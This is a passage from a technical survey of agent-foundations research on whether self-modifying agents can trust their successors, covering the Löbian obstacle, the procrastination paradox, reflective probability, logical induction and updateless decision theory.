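Each successor can use the same argument for its own successor. Since the theorem is true for every value of κ, the tank holds for any number of steps. The agents also keep their mathematical strength. When κ > 0, T[κ] proves the soundness schema for statements that do not mention κ, including the instance needed to show that all Goodstein sequences end. When κ = 0, the agent has nothing to prove.

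The method suits goals that require an agent to avoid something at every step. A goal like "the valve opens eventually" has no natural version for the next κ steps, because the valve can stay closed for any number of steps and still open later.

### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky described in 2013 what can go wrong with a goal of this second kind. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a simple version. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every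 step, so the agent never presses the button.

The agent's mistake is to trust its own later proofs without limit. Fallenstein and Soares formalize the argument with an agent whose default action is to press the button. An untrusted component may suggest an alternative, but it must supply a proof that the alternative is at least as good. If the agent's theory contains its own soundness schema, the theory proves that waiting is as good as pressing, and the agent waits forever. Such a theory is inconsistent anyway, by Löb's theorem. An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. In this sense the Löbian obstacle is "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox".

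The paradox also arises in consistent theories, so it is a useful test of any remedy. Agent n in a sequence of agents reasons in the theory Uₙ and may leave the button to its successors. It knows that agent n + 1 will either press the button or prove in Uₙ₊₁ that a later agent will press it. Using the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁, agent n concludes that the button will be pressed, and leaves it alone. Every agent does the same, so the button is never pressed and each agent has proved a false statement. Stuart Armstrong and Fallenstein generalized this argument to any infinite sequence in which each theory proves the soundness schema for the next. Such theories may be consistent, but the ordinary natural numbers do not satisfy them.

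T[κ] passes the test. All its theorems are true, so it cannot prove that a line of agents will press the button if they never do. The argument for waiting fails at κ = 0, where T[κ] does not guarantee that the successor's proofs are reliable.

The paradox may matter even if no real agent has infinitely many steps. A deadline does remove it, since the last agent before the deadline has no successor to rely on. But even in the infinite case, a person sees immediately that the button gets pressed only if someone presses it. A formal account of good reasoning that gets this wrong has left out something that people do when they reason, and we don't know whether the omission is harmless elsewhere. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system using probabilities in place of proofs, which the next section describes, faces the paradox in almost the same form.

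### Sound theories and limited trust

Sound theories can form an infinite sequence if each agent trusts its successor only on some statements. Fallenstein found such a sequence in 2013. It covers statements of the form "every number has property P", where a computer can check P for any given number. An example is "for every t, the tank holds up to time t", provided that the plant is computable.

One such construction reuses the search for a contradiction in ZFC. PA+k is PA with k layers of consistency statements. Let Vₙ be PA with one more axiom: "if x is the first number that codes a contradiction in ZFC, then PA+(x − n) is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, no such x exists, so the axiom is true and every Vₙ is sound. Vₙ proves that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent by considering two cases.

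- If ZFC is consistent, so is Vₙ₊₁, because ZFC proves all the axioms of Vₙ₊₁.
- If ZFC has a first contradiction x, then PA can verify this, and the extra axiom of Vₙ₊₁ reduces to "PA+(x − n − 1) is consistent". That statement is an axiom of PA+(x − n), so PA+(x − n) contains Vₙ₊₁. By the axiom of Vₙ, PA+(x − n) is consistent, and hence so is Vₙ₊₁.

If Vₙ₊₁ is consistent, every statement of the required form that it proves is true. If it proved that every number has P, and some number did not, it could also prove by direct computation that the number lacks P, and so would be inconsistent.

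The restriction still allows an agent to compare plans by their total reward, as Fallenstein and Soares show, provided that rewards count for less the later they come and the total is finite. "Plan A is at least as good as plan B" then means that A's reward up to any time t, plus the most it could still earn afterwards, is at least B's reward up to any time t′. If rewards are computable, checking each pair of times takes a finite calculation. An agent can therefore justify an unlimited number of rewrites of itself. Discounting also resolves the button case, because each delay lowers the reward for pressing it.

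Not every proof-based design can use this method. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is strictly better than continuing as it is. It cannot prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same theory. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it cannot prove its own consistency either, and that an inconsistent machine could accept any plan, including, by luck, the best one. The machine therefore cannot rule out that it would do just as well without the rewrite, so it cannot prove that the rewrite is strictly better.

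In *Vingean Reflection*, a report MIRI released in January 2015, Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They defend the research by arguing that proof was then the best formal model of reasoning that respects the Vingean principle. On this view, the button matters mainly as a test that more realistic models should also pass.

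### A successor that thinks but does not act

The obstacle arises even when the successor can only search for proofs and report when it finds one. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) considers a machine M that may perform some action once it has established a sentence φ. M builds such an assistant, which reasons in the same system as M. When the assistant reports a proof of φ, M learns that φ has a proof but cannot conclude φ. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

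Letting M act on □φ as well as on φ works for the assistant, but Weaver gives two cases where it fails. In one, M proves φ ∨ □φ. Either disjunct should allow the action, but M may be unable to prove either one separately. In the other, M may act if φ(n) holds for every n, and it can prove that every φ(n) has a proof. M cannot conclude from this that φ(n) holds for every n, and no consistent, computably axiomatized extension of PA always permits that step. For example, let φ(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". The system can prove that every φ(n) has a proof, because if n codes no such proof, a finite check confirms this, and if n does code one, the system proves everything. Concluding that φ(n) holds for every n would then prove the system's own consistency.

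Weaver's solution is to add a new predicate, "is assertible", which means roughly that there is a perfect rational justification for a sentence. Two principles govern its relation to truth:

- Capture: if φ, then φ is assertible. Weaver accepts this as an axiom.
- Release: if φ is assertible, then φ. Weaver does not accept this, because it would vouch for all justifications at once, including those that use release itself.

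He also uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. This matters for a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L held, it would be assertible by capture, and also not assertible, so L is false. Adding release would lead to a contradiction, because L could then be assertible only if it were true. Since L is false, it would not be assertible, which would make L true.

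Let S be a theory that extends PA, and let S* be S with the assertibility axioms and one more, which states that all the other axioms of S* are assertible. S* proves the single statement "every theorem of S* is assertible". The proof is by induction on derivations. The other axioms are assertible by the added axiom, which is itself assertible by capture, and the logical rules preserve assertibility. S* also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because without release S* cannot conclude from this that it is consistent.

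The puzzles are resolved if M may act whenever φ is assertible. The assistant's report shows that φ is assertible. From φ ∨ □φ, M concludes that φ is assertible, by capture if φ holds and by the statement about theorems if □φ holds. If every φ(n) has a proof, then every φ(n) is assertible, and one of Weaver's axioms implies that "φ(n) for every n" is assertible too. Weaver also proves that if S is sound, S* never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible, so M does not act on one.

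Because M can no longer conclude φ itself, the method is less helpful for a successor that acts on its own. Suppose the successor acts when it has proved "it is assertible that the tank will hold". M can conclude only "it is assertible that it is assertible that the tank will hold", and removing the extra layer would require release. M's own rule would have to accept one more layer than the successor's rule, so the number of accepted layers would fall with each successor, just as the number of soundness schemas does.

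### Reflection in a theorem prover

In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist then at Cambridge, moved from theory to software by giving the proof assistant HOL4 a principle of the form "if φ has a proof, then φ". HOL4 is a program in which people write proofs that a small trusted core checks. It is one of several proof assistants that use higher-order logic (HOL), a system considerably stronger than PA.

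HOL cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so Fallenstein and Kumar added the set-theoretic assumption that a large cardinal exists. This is an infinite size so great that the sets below it form a universe in which all of HOL's axioms hold. With this assumption, the theorem prover HOL4 can describe a model of HOL and prove that everything HOL proves is true in the model. Getting from "φ is true in the model" to φ also requires a proof that φ means the same thing inside the model as outside. If φ mentions lists of numbers, for example, the model's lists must correspond to the lists that HOL4 works with. Fallenstein and Kumar's program constructs a proof of this correspondence for each φ it receives, and HOL4's core checks the result, so errors in the program do not make the conclusion unreliable.

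The assumption is again an extra layer, because HOL with a large cardinal proves that HOL without one is reliable. Proving the same of a successor that also relies on the cardinal requires a second, larger one. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore extended the method to use an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, with an unspecified position in it playing the role of κ. They call this model polymorphism and intend it for verifying programs that replace themselves.

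A system can also avoid the question by keeping its proof checker fixed while other parts change. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin 2026) describes a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs, in which each level can modify the one below. Every modification must come with a proof that the core of the Lean proof assistant accepts. In one example, the proof must show that everything that worked before still gives the same result. A change that makes (2 3 4), formerly meaningless, evaluate to 24 passes this test, but one that doubles every number the interpreter returns fails because no such proof exists. The policy for admitting changes can also be modified, but only if the modification passes the check one level higher. Because each change comes with its own proof, the system never has to trust proofs it has not seen, and only the proposer, which may be a language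 model, has to search for them. The design does not deal with a successor that uses a new checker of equal strength, and the paper lists the proof theory of repeated reflection among its open questions.

### Knowledge and belief without introspection

An agent without a proof checker can also face these problems, because Löb's theorem applies to any notion of belief that satisfies the three derivability conditions, if the agent can form self-referring sentences. For belief, condition 3 is positive introspection, the principle that an agent who believes φ believes that it believes φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* examines how this affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Here Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ".

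| Logic | Basic requirement | Positive introspection | Negative introspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 (knowledge) | Kφ → φ | yes | no |
| S5 (knowledge) | Kφ → φ | yes, derivable | yes |
| KD45 (belief) | ¬B⊥ | yes | yes |
| The two replacements | Kφ → φ and ¬B⊥ | no | no |

Negative introspection means that an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not, and likewise for belief. S4 and S5 contain the truth axiom Kφ → φ, so they fail by the argument that showed why GL must omit it. KD45 has only the weaker ¬B⊥, but it fails too, because ¬B⊥ is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥, the only instance of the truth axiom that the argument uses.

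The replacements drop introspection for both knowledge and belief. They keep the truth axiom, the consistency of belief and the principle that an agent believes whatever it knows. Each adds a weaker link between belief and knowledge. In the logic of Reasonable Belief, an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. The logic of Supported Belief requires only that such an agent does not know that it fails to know φ.

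Without positive introspection, the proof of Löb's theorem fails for belief, and a model with two worlds shows that the theorem itself fails. Let the worlds be w and v, with v the only world accessible from either, and let p be false at v. At v the agent does not believe p, so Bp → p is true there. At w the agent therefore believes Bp → p, but it does not believe p.

The repair is incomplete because the truth axiom leads to a contradiction even without Löb's theorem or introspection. Let P be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know P". If the agent knew P, then P would be true, so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know P, which is what P states, so we have proved P. Both replacement logics include the rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent also knows P, which is a contradiction. Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in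 1963. The two logics are therefore consistent only if the agent cannot form sentences like P about its own knowledge, although they are meant for agents that can. The belief operator alone avoids this contradiction because ¬B⊥ is weaker than the truth axiom. Keeping the knowledge operator would require giving up either the rule or the truth axiom as a general law. Without the truth axiom, the agent has no soundness schema, like a mathematician working in PA.

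## Can a system give probabilities to statements about its own probabilities?

In each of the systems so far, an agent either accepts a sentence or does not. In a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz instead gave every sentence a probability, including sentences about those probabilities. They were looking for a way around the Löbian obstacle, but their result bears most directly on Alfred Tarski's theorem about truth.

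### Tarski's theorem

Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. Suppose that a formula True(x) held of exactly the numbers that code true sentences. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G such that PA proves G ↔ ¬True(the code of G). If G is true, then True does not hold of its code, and if G is false, then True does hold of its code. Both cases contradict the assumption about True. The same argument does not rule out a formula that defines provability, because a sentence can be true without having a proof.

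Logicians usually respond in one of two ways. Some put each language's truth predicate in a richer language, so that the languages form a hierarchy like the theories T+1, T+2 and so on. Others let sentences like G be undefined, meaning neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, which announced the 2013 result, objects that a language of the second kind cannot express that a sentence is undefined, and that many useful statements about the system itself become undefined, not only the paradoxical ones.

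Using probabilities does not by itself avoid Tarski's theorem. If a function gave probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, "has probability 1" would mean "is true". Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel conclude in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) that no arithmetical formula defines such a function. No program can compute one either, because arithmetic can describe what any program does. The result does not rule out a system that describes its probabilities with a new symbol instead of an arithmetical formula, as the 2013 draft does.

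### The reflection principle

Let T be a theory that contains PA and can express statements about rational numbers. We extend its language with a new symbol P. The system also has a function P that assigns a number to every sentence of the enlarged language. P refers to the symbol inside quotation marks and to the function elsewhere.

The function must be coherent. This means that there is a way of drawing a structure at random, from those that satisfy T's axioms, so that P(φ) is the chance that φ is true in the structure drawn. Theorems of T then have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0. A coherent function may still be wrong about itself. It could give φ probability 1 and also give probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) = 0". To rule this out, one would like the following for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

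a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

No coherent probability function P satisfies the principle that a statement about P's own values is true exactly when P gives it probability 1. Let G be a sentence for which the theory T proves G ↔ "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is less than 1, then by the principle "P(G) < 1" has probability 1. G is equivalent to that sentence, so P(G) is also 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, then "P(G) < 1" also has probability 1, so by the principle P(G) is less than 1, which is again a contradiction.

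Christiano and his co-authors keep only one direction, which they call the reflection principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If the probability that the tank will hold is 0.97, the system is certain that this probability lies between 0.969 and 0.971, and between 0.96999 and 0.97001. The principle does not make it certain that the probability is exactly 0.97. A form of the other direction also follows, for intervals that include their endpoints:

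if P("a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b") > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

Suppose that P(φ) were below a. The system would then be certain of "P(φ) < a", so it would give probability 0 to "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b". The same argument works if P(φ) is above b.

### The probabilistic liar

Let p be a fraction greater than 0 and at most 1, and let G be a sentence for which T proves G ↔ "P(G) < p".

- If P(G) is less than p, the system is certain of "P(G) < p" and hence of G. That makes P(G) equal to 1, which is not less than p.
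- If P(G) is greater than p, the system is certain of "P(G) > p", which contradicts G. That makes P(G) equal to 0, which is not greater than p.

So P(G) is exactly p. For p = 0.3, the system gives G probability 0.3 and is certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001. Because G is equivalent to "P(G) < 0.3", the system also gives that statement probability 0.3, and gives "P(G) ≥ 0.3" probability 0.7. It is uncertain only whether P(G) is below 0.3 by an amount smaller than every fraction 1/n. If the principle allowed a = b, the system would be certain that P(G) is exactly 0.3. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0 rather than 0.3.

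Two different ordinary numbers always differ by more than 1/n for some natural number n, but some structures in the random draw also contain nonstandard numbers. In those structures, dividing 1 by a number larger than every natural number gives a positive amount smaller than every 1/n. In the structures where G is true, the symbol P assigns G a value below 0.3 by such an amount.

The system can even be certain of something false. When p = 1, P(G) is 1, so the system is certain that P(G) < 1. It is therefore certain that P(G) is at most 1 − 1/n for some n, yet for each particular n it is certain that P(G) is greater than 1 − 1/n. Many theories of probability rule out this combination with a condition from the logician Haim Gaifman, which requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers up to n has it.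 Any function that satisfies the reflection principle violates Gaifman's condition. The agents in the procrastination paradox had beliefs of the same form about when the button would get pressed, which may be why probabilities do not remove that paradox.

### Why such a function exists

Let A be the set of all coherent functions that give T's axioms probability 1. Each function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every sentence, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per sentence. A is convex, because any weighted average of two functions in A is also in A. It is also compact, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of closed and bounded.

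For each function P in A, let f(P) be the set of functions Q in A that give probability 1 to every sentence "a < P(φ) < b" that is true of P. The reflection principle holds for P exactly when P belongs to f(P). The set f(P) is never empty, because we can take any structure that satisfies T, interpret the symbol P as the function P, and let Q give probability 1 to every sentence that is true in that structure.

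*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* outlines the rest of the proof, which uses a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani. Suppose that f assigns a non-empty convex subset of A to each point of A. If f has a closed graph, then by Kakutani's theorem some P belongs to f(P). Having a closed graph means that if functions P₁, P₂, … approach P and Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, and each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ), then Q belongs to f(P).

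The proof needs strict inequalities at this step. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) for all large enough n. Those Qₙ give "a < P(φ) < b" probability 1, so their limit Q does too. If the endpoints were included, P(φ) could equal a while every Pₙ(φ) was slightly below a. No Qₙ would then have to give "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b" positive probability, and Q might not either.

### What becomes of Löb's theorem

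The obvious probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would be that a system certain of "if φ has high probability, then φ" must be certain of φ. The reflection principle conflicts with this. Let φ be 0 = 1, which has probability 0. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that this probability is less than 1/2. It is therefore certain of "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 1/2, then 0 = 1", because it is certain that the first half is false, yet it is not certain of 0 = 1. PA cannot prove the corresponding sentence about proofs, □⊥ → ⊥.

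Löb's proof must therefore fail somewhere. In *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, Maurmann (2014) finds that all three derivability conditions have probabilistic counterparts. Condition 3, for example, becomes "if P(φ) > a, then P("P(φ) > a") = 1". To follow the proof, let θ be any sentence and L a sentence equivalent to "if P(L) > 0, then P(θ) = 1".

1. Suppose that P(L) > 0. By the reflection principle, the system is certain of "P(L) > 0".
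2. L and "P(L) > 0" together imply "P(θ) = 1", so that sentence has positive probability.
3. By the form of the principle that includes endpoints, P(θ) is 1.
4. Hence, if P(L) > 0, then P(θ) = 1.

Line 4 is what L states, so in PA the next step would be to conclude L. That step fails here because line 4 is a fact about the function, and the reflection principle makes the system certain only of such facts that it can express with strict inequalities. Line 4 amounts to "P(L) = 0 or P(θ) = 1", which concerns exact values. If P(θ) is less than 1, L has probability 0 even though what it states is true of the function. Maurmann tried other combinations of strict and non-strict inequalities in L, and each time the proof failed because it needed exactness that the principle does not provide.

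Löb's theorem also settled Henkin's question, but the answer to the probabilistic version is less definite. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "P(H) > a", for some a between 0 and 1. The reflection principle restricts P(H) to 0, a or 1, but does not obviously determine which.

### What the system cannot know or compute

The reflection principle is true of P, but P cannot give the principle probability 1 as a general law. Take the liar sentence G with p = 1, so that the system is certain of "P(G) < 1". Suppose the system is also certain that its probabilities are coherent and obey the reflection principle. It can then infer that "P(G) < 1" has probability 1, and that the equivalent sentence G does too. The system is therefore certain of both P(G) = 1 and P(G) < 1, which is impossible.

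Giving the general law a small probability leads to the same contradiction. Since "P(G) < 1" has probability 1, it would hold in some of the structures where the general law holds, and those structures would be contradictory. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a result of this kind. It rules out making a system more reflective by repeatedly conditioning on its own reflection principle, as had been hoped, because a system cannot condition on a statement to which it gives probability 0. An agent built on this P could rely on its probabilities one sentence at a time, but it could not use the general law in an argument about all the judgments a successor might make.

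Kakutani's theorem shows that a suitable function exists without giving a way to find it, and no program can compute one. If a program could calculate P(φ) to any desired accuracy, it could go through all the sentences in order and build up a theory. At each sentence φ, the probabilities of φ and ¬φ, given the choices made so far, add up to 1. At least one is therefore greater than 1/3, and the program can find one that is and add that sentence to the theory. It would then list a consistent theory that contains PA and settles every sentence, which Gödel's and Rosser's results rule out. The argument uses only coherence, so the difficulty does not come from self-reference. Mercier and colleagues similarly find that when probabilities over arithmetic are based on what is provable instead of what is true, some of the resulting functions are definable in arithmetic, but none is computable.

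### Leaving some probabilities open

Philosophers have studied the same problem for rational belief, where a natural principle is positive introspection for certainty: anyone who gives φ probability 1 also gives probability 1 to the claim that they do. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that this principle is inconsistent with a minimal set of axioms for probability. The proof resembles Montague's argument about knowledge, with introspection in place of the truth axiom. Let λ be equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". If λ had probability 1, then by introspection it would be certain that λ has probability 1, and hence certain that λ is false, which is a contradiction. So λ does not have probability 1, which proves λ. But the axioms give probability 1 to whatever is proved, so λ has probability 1 after all. The reflection principle avoids this result because,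 when φ has probability 1, it makes the system certain only that φ's probability is greater than 1 − 1/n, for each n.

In *How to express self-referential probability* (2015), the philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore instead leaves some probabilities undetermined. She adapts Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, in which sentences become true or false in stages and some never become either. Her version starts from a set of possible worlds, each with a probability distribution that represents what an agent believes there. For example, suppose a coin lands heads in one world and tails in another, and in both worlds the agent gives each outcome probability 1/2. At an early stage, "P(heads) = 1/2" becomes true in both worlds. At the next stage, "the agent is certain that P(heads) = 1/2" becomes true. This continues until a new stage adds nothing.

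A sentence G equivalent to "P(G) is not at least 1/2" never acquires a truth value in this way, because determining its truth value would first require knowing at which worlds G is true. The theory therefore implies that the probability of G is between 0 and 1 inclusive, but not that it is greater than 0 or less than 1.

Campbell-Moore also argues that principles about belief should use a truth predicate to move between a sentence and its name. Introspection then becomes a principle like "if it is true that φ has probability at least r, then it is certain that this is true", which does not apply to sentences that are neither true nor false. The agent can know ordinary probabilities exactly, with no infinitesimal error. But MIRI's objection to undefined sentences also applies here, and an agent that has to bet on every sentence still needs a number for G.

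### A market in sentences

A computable system's probabilities cannot be coherent at any given moment. Christiano gave up coherence in a 2014 report on a tractable way to assign probabilities to sentences. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), the main technical difficulty was relaxing logical consistency without losing useful inferences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented an algorithm whose probabilities are computable on every day n = 1, 2, 3, … and become coherent in the limit.

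The probability ℙₙ(φ) is the price on day n of a share that is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if φ is false. A theorem prover works through PA's proofs, and Dₙ is the set of sentences it has proved by day n. A trader is a program that decides on each day n, in time polynomial in n, how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. These amounts must vary continuously with the prices.

Let Tᵢ be the trades that a trader makes on day i. Let W be a "world", an assignment of true or false to every sentence that agrees with Dₙ and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Then W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is the trader's profit by day n if W is correct. The trader exploits the market if the set

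{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W agrees with Dₙ }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader risks a limited loss for a chance of unlimited profit. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader of this kind exploits the market.

Suppose PA proves φ but the price of φ keeps falling below 0.9. A trader can buy a share each time this happens. Its possible losses before the proof appears are limited, and after that each purchase earns more than 0.1, so its profit grows without limit. The criterion rules this out, so the price of φ must eventually stay above 0.9 and, by the same argument, above every other number below 1. Prices can also rise before the proofs are found. If a fast program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, then ℙₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 even if the prover would take far longer than n days to reach φₙ.

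Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a market by limiting each possible trader's budget and merging them all into one trader. Every day, the algorithm searches for prices at which the merged trader cannot make more than a tiny profit. A fixed point theorem again guarantees that such prices exist, and the traders have to respond continuously to prices so that the theorem applies.

The liar sentences behave much as they do under the reflection principle. Let Gₙ be equivalent to "ℙₙ(Gₙ) < p". If the price of Gₙ on day n is clearly below p, the share is worth 1 and traders profit by buying, and if it is clearly above p, the share is worth 0 and they profit by selling. The price therefore approaches p as n grows. The algorithm also satisfies a version of the reflection principle. If ℙₙ(φₙ) lies between a and b by a margin that shrinks to 0 as n grows, the price of "a < ℙₙ(φₙ) < b" on day n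 approaches 1.

The self-trust theorem concerns the market's opinion of its own later prices. Let f(n) be a day after n, let φ₁, φ₂, … be sentences that a fast program can list, and choose a threshold p. Roughly, the theorem is that

ℙₙ(φₙ, given that ℙ_f(n)(φₙ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "is at least, up to an error that shrinks to 0 as n grows". If the market learned today only that it will later give φₙ more than 90%, it would give φₙ about 90% or more today, without knowing what it will have worked out in between.

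The exact statement replaces the sharp condition "ℙ_f(n)(φₙ) > p" with a graded one. Let Iₙ be 0 if the later price is at most p, 1 if it is more than p + δ, and in proportion for prices between the two, where δ is a small positive number. Let 𝔼ₙ be the market's expected value on day n, and let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

𝔼ₙ(1(φₙ) × Iₙ) ≳ p × 𝔼ₙ(Iₙ).

The condition has to be graded because of liar sentences. Suppose φₙ is equivalent to "ℙ_f(n)(φₙ) < p". If the later price is even slightly above p, φₙ is false, so the market's probability for φₙ given such a price should be 0, not p. With the graded condition, a later price just above p makes Iₙ close to 0, so both sides of the inequality are close to 0 and the theorem holds.

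Unlike the proof-based agent in the chemical plant, a logical inductor can accept its own later judgments without seeing the reasoning behind them, because it can revise its prices and the theorem allows a small error. The guarantee holds only in the long run, with no set day by which the error must be small, and the algorithm is far too slow to use in practice. The guarantee also covers only the beliefs expressed in the same market's later prices, so it does not show that an agent acting on those beliefs would approve of a successor.

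## Do agents that maximise expected utility approve of their successors?

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. An agent that acts on probabilities therefore avoids the Löbian obstacle, but this does not settle whether it approves of its successors.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft made only a little progress on this question. Its abstract, reprinted in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, mentions "a very crude extension" to expected utility. Demski and colleagues proved the first general theorems in 2025, though they call their proofs sketches.

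### Trust as not wanting to change the other agent

Demski and colleagues divide an agent into moments, each of which makes one decision. One moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. An agent tiles if its earlier moments trust its later ones. The two moments need not belong to the same agent, so this definition of trust covers a person deciding whether to rely on an AI system. It also covers an AI system that is content to let people correct it or switch it off, which is known as corrigibility.

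Many agents that maximise expected utility do not trust themselves in this sense. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor named Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the flip, the expected gain is ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 for an agent that pays and $0 for one that refuses. Once the agent has seen heads, however, paying only loses it $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. If it could modify itself before the flip, it would make itself pay.

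### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 to remove this conflict. An updateless agent evaluates its options with the probabilities it started with, even after it has made observations, so it does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. It pays Omega after heads because a policy of paying had an expected value of $45 under those probabilities.

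A policy is a table that lists an action for every possible observation, with the agent's memories counted as part of the observation. Let E be expected utility according to the original probabilities. UDT has two versions:

- UDT 1.0 fills in one entry at a time. When it observes o, it takes the action a for which E(utility, given that I do a on observing o) is highest.
- UDT 1.1 chooses the whole table at once. It adopts the policy π for which E(utility, given that my policy is π) is highest.

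Dai introduced the second version in 2010, after finding that the first can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. The agent knows these rules throughout.

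UDT 1.1 compares complete policies and presses green twice. UDT 1.0 considers each press separately, so its choice depends on what it expects of the other press. Let r be the probability it assigns to the other press being red, regardless of its current choice. Green is worth $10 × (1 − r) and red is worth $5 × r, so it presses red whenever r is more than 2/3. A UDT 1.0 agent that expects itself to press red will do so both times and get $5.

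### Two short theorems

To study whether such an agent prefers to modify itself, Demski and colleagues mark some actions as self-modifying. Each of these actions forces certain entries of the agent's table to take particular values, and each has a harmless look-alike. For example, if the action is a robot altering its circuits with a soldering iron, the look-alike is the robot pretending to do so, which outside observers cannot distinguish from the real modification.

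Suppose the program that runs the chemical plant can rewire itself in the evening so that it will keep the valve shut if an alarm sounds, and that its policy is to rewire in the evening and open the valve at the alarm. Because it rewires, it will actually keep the valve shut. Its effective policy is therefore to pretend to rewire in the evening, which looks the same from outside, and to keep the valve shut at the alarm. In general, we obtain the effective policy by replacing a self-modifying action with its look-alike, changing the policy entries that the action would have changed, and repeating this until no self-modifying actions are left.

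The first assumption, Policy Fairness, is that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, the world may penalize an agent for walking east, because the agent can walk another way, but not for being written in C++. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since any tiling theorem would be false in a world that penalized agents for not modifying themselves.

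By Theorem 1, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if Policy Fairness holds. Any self-modifying policy has an effective policy π, which contains no self-modification and is therefore its own effective policy. Since the two policies have the same effective policy, Policy Fairness implies that they have the same expected utility. The theorem does not specify what the agent does when there is a tie.

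UDT 1.0 needs another assumption, because the button game gives it a reason to modify itself. Suppose an agent that expects to press red can, at its first choice, press green and modify itself to press green the second time. It would then expect $10 instead of $5. The Policy Coordination assumption rules out such cases by requiring that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action in that policy, taken alone, looks at least as good as the action the agent would take. An agent that keeps pressing red violates this, because "green both times" is the better policy but pressing green looks worse at each step.

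Theorem 2 states that, given both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action:

1. Suppose that on observing o it strictly prefers a self-modifying action m to every ordinary action, so that its policy lists m for o.
2. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy is as good overall as its own policy.
3. By Policy Coordination, the action that the effective policy lists for o looks at least as good as m.
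4. That action is an ordinary one, because effective policies contain no self-modification. This contradicts line 1.

### Trusting a choice without predicting it

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with either theorem. UDT 1.1 computes its whole table in a single calculation, so no part of the agent ever has to trust another part. Nobody could build a powerful agent that way, since a realistic agent must do new thinking in new situations. Theorem 2 does involve separate decisions, but the agent trusts itself only because Policy Coordination amounts to assuming that its decisions are good.

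The missing element is the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose particular choices it cannot foresee. The principle also counts against reflective oracles, an earlier idea for modelling agents that reason about one another. These oracles let an agent look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski's call for participants in a 2025 research programme, tiling results based on them would not solve the problem, because it is easy to trust someone whose every action one can predict.

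Theorem 3 gets closer to the Vingean principle by having the agent reason about its own decision rule. Suppose the agent now observes o, and a self-modifying action m would change what it does on observing o′. The theorem has five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modifying action changes exactly one entry of the table, which is not its own entry, and the action it forces there is an ordinary one.
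- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Taking m has the same expected utility as taking its look-alike, given that the agent was going to take the forced action at o′ anyway.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will lead to.
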